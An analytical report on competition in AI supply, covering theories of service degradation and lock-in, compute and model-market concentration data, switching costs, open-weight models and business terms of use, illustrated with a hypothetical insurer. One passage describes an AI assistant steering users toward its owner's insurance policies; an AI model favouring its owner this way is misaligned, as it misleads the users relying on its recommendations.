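Poor service also harms a rival indirectly, because a rival with fewer customers earns less from each improvement to its own application and so puts less effort into improving it. Calder, for example, might stop refining its claims procedures because the slow AI has already driven its customers away.

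### Getting worse after the customer commits

Besanson extends the model to two periods. Rivals first spend money building their products around the supplier's AI, after which switching suppliers is costly. The supplier treats them well at first to attract them, then lets the service deteriorate until they are only just willing to stay.

If Calder could earn 10 million dollars a year with another developer but switching would cost it 3 million, the supplier could push Calder's profit for that year down to 7 million. Besanson and Celani trace the name for this pattern, "open early / closed late", to remarks by Melissa Holyoak as a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission. A customer who expects this treatment may never sign up, so the supplier could gain by credibly promising to avoid it.

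Another extension covers AI assistants that choose which outside tools or services to use. The assistant's owner can steer requests to its own services, and its incentive to do so is stronger when its profit margin is higher, users are less attentive and the choice is harder to check. An assistant that recommends home insurance could favour its owner's policies without slowing Calder's service.

### How far to trust the result

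The proof derives the service qualities but takes the access fee as given, although the supplier is supposed to choose it. It therefore avoids the Chicago argument, because a supplier that could freely raise its fee might prefer that to damaging its rivals. Each rival in the model also pays a flat fee. Real APIs usually charge by use, so a rival that loses customers buys less, and damaging it costs the supplier more than the formula implies.

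Besanson acknowledges that assuming a single supplier is a larger simplification, since the market for business customers had three major suppliers in April 2026. Software that sends requests to several developers' models makes switching easier and weakens a supplier's incentive to degrade service. Besanson argues that one supplier is still a reasonable approximation for a product built closely around a particular model. This seems right for a firm like Calder if it has fine-tuned a closed model, but less so if it can easily move its procedures to another model.

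The paper also estimates how strong the incentive is for particular companies, and ranks Google and OpenAI highest. It describes these numbers as illustrative, with many of the inputs set by judgement. Google's published gap of 0.27 does not follow from the formula and the published inputs, which imply, at any market share, that Google would serve rivals better than itself. This is partly because the calibration uses a profit margin of 0.40, based on company accounts, while the logit formula never gives a margin below 1. The model is useful for showing which factors matter, but these estimates should carry little weight.

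### Keeping back the best model

Besanson extended the theory to cover tiered access because Anthropic limited a powerful model to selected partners in April 2026. The tier gap, τ, is the restricted model's lead over the public one, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability. Exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. The owner's gain from foreclosure rises with either number as long as the other is above zero.

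However, the proof leaves out the money that excluded customers would have paid for the better model, so excluding more customers always looks profitable. If 1,000 firms would each pay an extra 1 million dollars a year for access, withholding the model costs the owner 1 billion dollars a year before any savings on compute. Its own products would have to earn at least that much more to make up for the loss.

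Besanson also argues that the owner keeps its advantage for as long as it chooses not to release the model. This again depends on there being only one supplier, since another developer could release an equally good model. The advantage would last longer if the leader's internal model helped it pull further ahead, as Korinek and Vipra suggest it might.

Besanson's welfare formula allows for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Restricting such a model can benefit society even if it also increases the owner's profit, so it is hard to infer the owner's motive from the restriction alone.

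### Will there be only one supplier?

Much of this matters less if customers can choose among several good suppliers. The argument that they may not have this choice goes back to Korinek and Vipra, who first circulated their paper in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A 2024 version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, stated that the market for the most capable models would tend towards concentration because of economies of scale and scope.

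The reasoning is that a market of a given size can support fewer firms as the cost of entry rises, and each generation of models costs far more to train than the last. Spending on compute for a leading model had roughly tripled every year. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the market or the cost of training will grow faster.

The market initially became more competitive. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra accepted that competition was fierce, but pointed out that many online platform markets had started the same way. Companies lost money for years in the hope of dominating later, until most of them gave up and the one or few that survived could raise prices.

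AI differs from those platforms because a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people using ChatGPT, while people join a social network because others are on it. Data could have a similar effect if a popular model improves by learning from its users and becomes more popular as a result. This is called the data flywheel.

### When use improves the model

Zhang and Zhang build their model around this loop. Each developer gathers data from use, and that data gradually loses value. If developers gather useful data slowly compared with how fast it goes out of date, an early lead fades and several firms survive. If they gather it quickly enough, a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market.

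In the paper's simulation, the market tips toward monopoly when the ratio of data gathering to data decay passes about 1.5. At the baseline ratio of 1.2, four equal firms continue to coexist, and a firm that starts with 10 percent more data eventually loses its advantage. The paper's case for monopoly therefore requires a stronger flywheel than the one in its baseline.

The threshold itself is doubtful. It doesn't match Zhang and Zhang's formula, although they say it matches closely. In a steady state, new data exactly replaces expiring data, so the ratio cancels out of the formula. The baseline values then give about 1.6 on the side that favours tipping and 0.6 on the side that opposes it, so the market should tip even in the baseline. Zhang and Zhang also count the penalty for falling behind as a stabilising force in the formula, but blame it for a "Death Spiral" among lagging firms when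 they discuss the simulation.

Even if this threshold is wrong, the idea of a flywheel can still be right, depending on how much a developer learns from another day of use. Korinek and Vipra write that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. They also cite work by Joshua Gans, who found that lagging firms can catch up if extra data becomes less useful quickly enough. The flywheel also requires that the developer be allowed to train on what its customers send, which many business customers would want their contracts to prevent.

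### When the model absorbs the application

Zhang and Zhang also explain how a supplier could displace its customers without treating any of them badly. They imagine tasks arranged from easy to hard. The general model can do every task up to a certain difficulty, and an application makes money from a band of harder tasks just beyond that. As the model improves, it takes over the easiest tasks in that band, so the application's maker has to keep adding harder ones to stay in business.

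The maker falls behind if

new capability added per year < ordinary ageing + ξ × the model's growth rate

where the first two are fractions of what the application can already do, and ξ, from 0 to 1, measures how much the application overlaps with general AI skills. If models improve by 10 percent a year, an application with ξ at 0.2 loses 2 percent of its special capability annually, on top of ordinary ageing. One with ξ at 0.8 loses 8 percent. Zhang and Zhang call this the "Wrapper Trap", after the industry's name for products that add little to a rented model.

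When overlap (ξ) is low, progress in AI helps application makers by giving them a better input. In the simulations, this holds when ξ is below 0.2, but above 0.4 the losses outweigh the gains. If models improve by 20 percent a year and ξ is 0.4, applications lose more than 70 percent of their special capability within 15 years. The number of firms stays stable, but they survive by moving from one thin product to the next.

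These results follow from the assumption that better AI models take over tasks automatically. The owner never decides whether to offer a competing product, and the theory leaves out the fees the owner might lose by offering one. It therefore describes technical progress more than the owner's power. In this theory, a startup that only summarises documents could fail even if its supplier treated it fairly.

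For Calder, summarising a medical report probably has high overlap, and knowing which local roofers pad their invoices has low overlap. The theoretical model treats ξ as fixed, but in practice it could rise. If the developer trains its general AI model on insurers' claims files, that AI model may also learn which roofers pad their invoices.

### When supplier and customer merge

A developer could also buy an insurer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines this kind of merger with one developer, one customer and a second developer that arrives later. Its flywheel is different because use doesn't improve the underlying model but makes the customer better at working with it. In the basic version of the theory, this know-how is useless with any other model.

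The first developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. Openness includes public documentation and tools as well as downloadable weights. It makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of the published material also helps the customer adapt the newcomer's model. So the customer stays with the first developer only if its experience with that developer's model is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives it in adapting the newcomer's.

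The developer therefore has three strategies, depending on how much experience matters. When it matters little, the developer charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer leave later. When it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less to make leaving harder. When it matters most, the developer charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, which builds enough experience to keep the customer even if the developer is more open.

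A merger removes the fee between the two firms, so the merged firm has more reason to invest in its application. Korinek and Vipra list the same benefit, explaining that the final product can become too expensive when two companies each add a markup. The drawback in Xu and colleagues' analysis is that the merged firm must keep using its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

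Both effects can be large under the parameters used for the paper's charts. If experience has no value, two separate firms produce an application with a quality of 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second, after the customer has switched. The merged firm produces a quality of 6.3 in both periods, so consumers gain from the merger at first and then lose much more. If each unit of earlier use makes later adaptation 19 percent more efficient, the merged firm reaches 13.7 in the second period, and the merger benefits consumers and society overall.

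The harm depends heavily on the newcomer benefiting from what the first developer published. If the newcomer gained nothing from that work, the separate firms would reach only 5.6 in the second period with the other numbers unchanged, and the merger would be better in both periods even if experience had no value. Xu and colleagues also find that the harm shrinks if the merged firm can use the newcomer's model for some of its work.

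The model has only one customer, so the merged firm has no competing insurers to shut out. Besanson studies that danger, but assumes the competing insurers have no second developer to turn to. A real merger between an AI developer and an insurer could improve that insurer's service and worsen its competitors' service, and neither model covers both effects.

Xu and colleagues' results also give customers reason to be wary of low prices. A developer may charge Calder little in the early years because it expects Calder's staff to become experts in its model. When part of that expertise carries over to other models, Calder is harder to keep as a customer.

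## Market data: who owns the machines and models, and can customers leave?

In the theories above, how badly a supplier can treat Calder Mutual depends largely on how many other suppliers Calder could use and how much switching would cost. Both are at least partly measurable. The figures come from surveys, chip sales, payment records and traffic through software gateways. Some of the firms that publish them own a stake in one of the companies they rank.

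### Who owns the compute

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so the research group Epoch AI estimates who owns them. By its estimate, the five largest American hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chips that Google designed account for almost 4 million of that. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world total.

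Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker sold, mainly from the makers' revenue and average chip prices, and then divides those chips among the buyers. It assigns all chips designed by Google and Amazon to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide because Nvidia discloses only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had still been true in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch found this implausible and raised the figure to about 13 percent.

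The total for the five companies is more reliable than any one company's share, because Nvidia's statements limit the total but not how it is split. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, although Epoch doubts that smuggling is large enough to change the overall results. Epoch also converts between chip types using their maximum rated speed, and it groups smaller owners as "Other" without a full breakdown.

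### Owning compute and using it

The companies that own the most compute are not always the ones that use it to train and run the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute, in H100 equivalents, five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented |
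| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Parent company |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates all the AI compute running at that time at 16 million if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used about 38 percent of the total on the first estimate, or about half on the second. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent. Much of the rest runs things like smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds.

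The figure for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, that gives nearly the same result. The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which is not an ideal source because the two companies compete.

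There is still a lot of compute for others to rent, but this may not last. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers started with 20 percent of the world's computing power, and they and the world kept growing at those rates, the two would use about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it ignores whether anyone could pay for that much compute. But when Epoch made the calculation in May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30 percent that year, and Epoch considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

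Renting also makes frontier developers dependent on their suppliers. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google and has agreed to pay xAI, now SpaceXAI, up to 15 billion dollars a year for a whole data centre and part of another. Both suppliers sell competing models, so they have a motive to cut off Anthropic, which could itself cut off Calder. But they would then have to find another customer for a very large amount of compute.

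### Chokepoints behind the owners

Hyperscalers depend on suppliers, some of which have no competitors. Akimitsu measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly, and American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

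Cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one part, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, so that market scores 10,000. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. It has already used this position to require export licences in 2023 and ban sales to the United States in 2024.

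These chokepoints matter a great deal for who can build the next data centre, but less for Calder's claims. A chip keeps working after it leaves the factory, and ASML cannot see or stop what an insurer does with it. A company that runs the model has far more control over any particular customer, even if its market is much less concentrated.

### Who sells the models

Whether the market for models is concentrated depends on what one counts. Suppliers bill for models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Akimitsu measures concentration by the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and gets an index of only 1,149 for July 2026. No supplier had as much as a fifth of the traffic. On this measure, models are the least concentrated layer.

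Money gives a very different answer. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on how businesses buy AI, estimates that Anthropic took 55 percent of their spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. The index is then:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5 percent could add at most 25 points, if a single firm had all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same index, here about 2.5. Menlo's shares for the year before were 40, 27 and 21 percent, which give an index of 2,770, equivalent to about 3.6 equally large firms. Measured by spending, the model market is about as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory, and its concentration rose within a year.

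Part of the gap comes from prices, since a token from a leading closed model costs several times as much as one from an open model. Another part comes from OpenRouter's users, who are not typical. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it because the figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Tokens may be a fair measure of how much text the models process, but spending is probably the better guide to power because it shows what customers will pay for when cheaper models are available.

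However, Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures draw on a survey of about 400 American decision makers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of technology chiefs at 100 very large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which OpenAI had about 56 percent of spending. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out, so each survey puts its investor's own company first. Timing could explain the difference, since the surveys were eight months apart and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Both surveys still show a concentrated market, and a 56 percent share alone adds 3,136 to the index.

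Payment records don't depend on what executives remember or choose to say. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, can see which suppliers its American customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. The news site VentureBeat runs surveys with broader questions. Its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) ranks Google first because 68 percent of companies surveyed use its cloud or its Gemini models for AI in production. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) puts OpenAI first when companies are asked whose platform they mainly build their agents on.

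| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on model APIs, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Businesses that pay the supplier, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Companies that use the supplier in production, September 2026 | – | 41% | 68% |
| Companies that build agents mainly on its platform, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

For a firm like Calder, the last row may matter most, even though only 162 companies answered that question. A firm that only sends requests to a model can switch fairly easily. If Calder builds its whole claims procedure out of one supplier's agent tools, it would have to replace those tools as well as the model in order to leave.

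The leaders' positions are also unstable, since a market can be highly concentrated at any one time without the same firms staying on top. In Menlo's figures, Google lost more than half of its share of spending within a year, and the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in one month.

### Prices are falling, but not equally

Token prices are falling fast, whereas one might expect them to stay high if owners had a lot of power over price. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens dropped 21 percent in a month. In *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, Kitson (2026) reports a fall of 23.2 percent in August at Vercel, whose gateway connects developers to many models.

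But average prices can fall without any supplier charging less if customers move to cheaper models. That was happening at Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56 percent of tokens that month. Menlo's figures make it possible to roughly separate price cuts from switching. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Menlo report, says open models now cost about 0.13 dollars per million tokens, less than a third of the price a year earlier. Closed models cost about 0.70 dollars. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that open models rose from 11 to 19 percent of tokens over the same year but fell from 6 to 4 percent of spending.

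A year earlier, open models accounted for 11 percent of tokens, at about 0.43 dollars, and 6 percent of spending, which implies that closed models cost about 0.83 dollars. Over the year, then, closed models became about 16 percent cheaper and open models about 70 percent cheaper. This is a rough estimate because the shares are rounded, and buyers of closed models were also getting much better models for their money. Even so, the owners of closed models seem to have avoided most of the price cuts.

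Even one strong competitor seems able to limit what an owner can demand of customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts for customers who have used up the tokens they bought. OpenAI responded by being more flexible. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at a price 20 percent lower than that of the version it replaced.

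### Can customers leave?

Many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. In early 2026, Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year before. By October, 56.8 percent of businesses paid any AI supplier, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI.

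Large companies go further. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81 percent of the technology chiefs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68 percent. Databricks, which sells a gateway for reaching several suppliers' models, sees the same trend among more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Its customers are a skewed sample, because a company that wants only one supplier has less use for a gateway.

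Paying two suppliers does not mean that either could take over the other's work. Calder might use Claude for claims and ChatGPT for marketing, and losing Claude would still stop the claims. A better test is what happens when a company replaces the model inside a system that people already rely on. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, put this question to people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47 percent of their companies had made such a swap. Of those:

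- 13 percent said it took almost no effort.
- 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month.
- 45 percent either got worse results and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model.

The companies that swapped are probably not typical, because a company that expects a swap to be very hard may never try. The survey therefore likely understates how hard a swap would be for the most dependent customers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which looks short compared with these numbers. Most companies could swap in that time, but some would have little time left for testing.

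Marshall's interviews suggest why switching takes so long. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around the way one model behaves, and a new model behaves differently even when it is more capable. Fine-tuning makes switching harder still. PayPal decided to do less of it because every new model had to be fine-tuned again. The theory predicted the same kind of lock-in for Calder's claims knowledge.

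Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, by contrast, calls the cost of switching between models "minimal". But its example is OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and an engineer who tries a different assistant can check the result immediately. Engineering teams also account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian can assign to a department. So companies may be able to move most of their AI spending fairly easily, but not the systems that deal with customers' claims.

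### Do open-weight models keep owners in check?

The main argument against worrying about owners is that customers could always download an open-weight model instead. If that model is nearly as good, a developer that overcharges or mistreats its customers will lose them.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had been about four months since January on its index of general capability, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, put the lag at about 4.4 months. It used tests by the evaluation group METR that rate models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The gap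 on Epoch's index was then 5 points, but it changes with each release.

Mozilla adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours. Most claims take a handler much less time than that, so an open model might well be good enough for Calder. A four-month lag matters more to a software company whose competitors all use the newest model. The lag can be longer than published scores suggest if developers keep stronger models to themselves.

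So far, though, few businesses have moved to open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites Ramp data showing that in July, 6.1 percent of businesses that buy AI were paying for platforms that run open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic and suggests this is why there had been no broad price cuts. An alternative can restrain an owner even if few customers use it, but only if the owner believes that customers would switch. Closed models' prices have fallen much less, which suggests that this threat is still fairly weak for the best models.

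#### Who publishes them

Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to the full logs. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody actually uses.

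Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 but very little by 2025. Among models created in the last year of the study, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, had 14 percent between them. Over 22 percent went to groups that don't train their own models but repackage other people's, for example by compressing them to fit on smaller machines.

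Downloads are a poor measure of business use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for two years counts the same as a student who deletes it the next day. In Menlo's data, the market is much more concentrated by spending than by downloads. Of the money American companies spend on open models, 89 percent goes to Chinese models and 61 percent to the Kimi models of one company, Moonshot AI. The shares listed by 观察者网 give a concentration index of about 4,100, nearly the same as for the whole API market.

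That number means something different here because other companies can run the same models and compete on price. Calder would depend on Moonshot AI only for new versions.

#### Running them still takes compute

Kimi K2, an earlier model in that series, has about a trillion weights. It uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes it fast for its size, but all of them have to be in memory. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 H100s, and a busy service needs more. Most people who download models choose much smaller ones. In 2025 the average downloaded model had about 20 billion weights, and the median had 406 million.

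Few companies have the staff for this either. The Menlo report found that only 10 percent of AI developers retrain models for their own purposes, and 91 percent of those rely on outside partners. Buying machines can also be wasteful. In the VentureBeat survey, 81 percent of companies running AI in production said the chips they used sat idle at least half the time. A cloud company can use idle chips for other customers' work. In the same survey, 27 percent of companies could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they may not know which ones they could take elsewhere.

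Most users of open models will therefore rent machines, which they can do only while there are some to spare. Epoch estimated in its June brief that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold. If OpenAI and Anthropic outbid everyone else for compute, Calder might be unable to afford the machines to run even a free model.

### Who controls the owners

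The big cloud companies rent computing power to the frontier developers, resell their models and own stakes in them. Market shares don't show these ties because they count each company separately. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents obtained by The New York Times, but had no voting rights or board seats. Later investments will have changed these figures.

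They also share revenue. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic reportedly passes on about half of its gross margin. These payments totaled $360 million in 2025, or 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales.

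Google therefore makes money from Anthropic's success as well as from its own models. This gives it less reason to sabotage Anthropic, but also less reason to compete hard on price. If the two acted as one firm, the index for API spending would rise from 4,067 to 5,057. That is an extreme case, because an investor without votes cannot set Anthropic's prices.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how little say its investors have. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On nearly all other matters, 50.1 percent of the votes belong to one special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders hold together. They would therefore keep control even if they gave away their other shares, as they have largely pledged to do. They lose control only if fewer than three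 of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although amendments could change it.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from a cloud company or fund that might buy up its shares to change how it treats customers. It also means that a pension fund with millions of Anthropic shares has a claim on profits but no more chance than Calder of overruling the founders.

### One customer among thousands

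A supplier can raise its fees or worsen its service only until switching would cost Calder less than staying, whether the supplier has 9 percent of the market or 55. A small supplier could have more power over Calder than the market leader if its tools are so badly documented that switching is harder.

Calder's main protection is that other customers have the same terms. If the supplier raises its list price, the customers who can leave will do so, and the supplier has to weigh the fees it loses from them against what it gains from Calder. This protects Calder much less when the supplier decides something customer by customer, such as discounts, usage limits or whether to keep serving an account.

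A customer's size also matters. In Kharazian's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Those customers can bargain, and some could probably afford to run their own models. Calder is not among them, and if its supplier cut it off, work on 2,000 claims a day would stop with no visible change in the supplier's market share.

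## Contracts: what the terms of use say and whether courts would enforce them

Calder Mutual is too small to negotiate much with an AI developer, so it will probably get the standard terms for business customers. Under these terms, the developer can raise prices, change the rules and suspend service, and it owes Calder little if Calder's claims department stops working. Courts might refuse to uphold some of the conditions, especially limits on what customers do with a model's outputs, but the developer can usually enforce them without a court by closing the customer's account.

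### What customers may do

Each developer spreads its rules over several documents. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to 17 June 2025. Customers must also follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. The table uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. The January 2026 version still gives customers ownership of their outputs and excludes liability for lost profits, according to clauses quoted by ConductAtlas. The last column uses the 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the latest version of which took effect on 23 March 2026.

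| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The customer owns them | The customer owns them | Google does not claim them |
| Competing use | No training of models that compete with OpenAI, with two exceptions | No competing products or services; no training of AI models on outputs without permission | No models that compete with Google's services |
| Purposes | No illegal uses or uses that its separate policies ban | No illegal uses, weapons, mass disinformation and much else; extra conditions for insurance and ten other fields | No clinical use; no services aimed at under-18s |
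| Place and ownership | Supported countries only | Supported regions only; no firms with majority owners based elsewhere | Available regions only |

Calder would own the letters, summaries and decisions that its agents write. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer their rights, "if any", in outputs to the customer. The qualification is there because they may have no rights to transfer. Neither company may train on Calder's claims files unless Calder agrees. ConductAtlas reports the same restriction for Google's paid service, but not for its free one. These promises weaken the argument that AI providers gain a data flywheel from business customers.

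Calder owns the outputs, but the terms of use restrict which models it can train on them. OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer does not share them with others. Calder could therefore use an OpenAI model's past answers to train a filter that flags suspicious roofing invoices, but it would need Anthropic's permission to do this with Claude's answers.

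Anthropic also bans building "a competing product or service", and that ban could come to cover more products. Anthropic is already developing claims agents with Allianz. If Anthropic later sold its own claims service, and Calder licensed its claims software to other insurers, that software might become a competing product even if Calder hadn't changed it.

#### A supplier's rule about refusing claims

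Anthropic's usage policy affects Calder's daily work more than any other document. It lists pricing an insurance policy, cancelling one and deciding a claim as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it. The insurer must also tell the policyholder that AI was involved.

Anthropic waives the human review only when the insurer pays the claim in full. Suppose a quarter of Calder's 2,000 daily claims end in a refusal or a reduced payment. Its 40 remaining employees would have to review 500 claims a day, or about 12 each. At half an hour per review, each employee would spend more than six hours a day on reviews, and they also have to settle the hardest cases. Calder might start paying small doubtful claims in full because refusing them would take too much staff time.

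A private supplier wrote this rule and can change it, although many policyholders would welcome it and a legislature might well pass something like it. In 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses, so a vendor selling claims software to insurers could have considered itself exempt. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude for these decisions. Anthropic had published it by 21 October, which gave a vendor relying on the old reading at least three weeks to adapt.

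#### A rule about who owns the customer

Developers commonly limit sales to certain countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added a limit based on ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. If a Chinese insurer bought 51 percent of Calder, Calder would lose Claude even if its offices, staff and policyholders stayed where they were. A Chinese bidder would therefore have to deduct the cost of replacing the claims system from its offer.

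Anthropic gave national security as its main reason and also mentioned that such companies could use distillation to compete with American developers. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". An owner may therefore refuse customers even when it loses a lot of money in the short run, which a theory based only on current profit would not predict.

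### What the owner may do

The agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading sellers of model access to businesses, give them the following powers.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raise list prices | 14 days after posting | 30 days after posting |
| Change the terms | With 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the effect on customers to be material; otherwise at once | With 30 days' notice; at once if the law changes |
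| Suspend access | If the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or there is a security emergency | If it reasonably believes there is a security risk, a breach of the rules, a legal bar or a material rise in its costs; or if a vendor cuts it off |
| End the contract | After a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days, or if the customer becomes insolvent | For any reason, with 30 days' notice |
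| Limit damages | Total of 12 months' fees; no lost profits | Total of 12 months' fees; no lost profits or costs of a substitute |

OpenAI's terms are safer for a customer in the middle of a contract, because OpenAI cannot end it at will. Changes to the terms also don't affect most order forms that both sides have already signed, which favours customers large enough to negotiate one. If OpenAI materially reduces what the service can do, the customer may leave, but has only five working days to decide. Swapping models often takes weeks, so Calder would have to give notice before it knew whether a replacement worked.

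Leaving can also be expensive. Suppose Calder has committed to spending $1.2 million over a year and leaves after spending $300,000. Unless it can show that it left because OpenAI breached the contract, the remaining $900,000 could fall due immediately.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but it can end the whole contract in 30 days. Both sides must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before taking it to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Calder could therefore lose its service before an arbitrator received the case. Anthropic's terms allow Calder to ask a judge for an emergency order in the meantime. OpenAI's agreement exempts such orders from arbitration only when they would stop misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, so the exemption helps OpenAI more than its customers.

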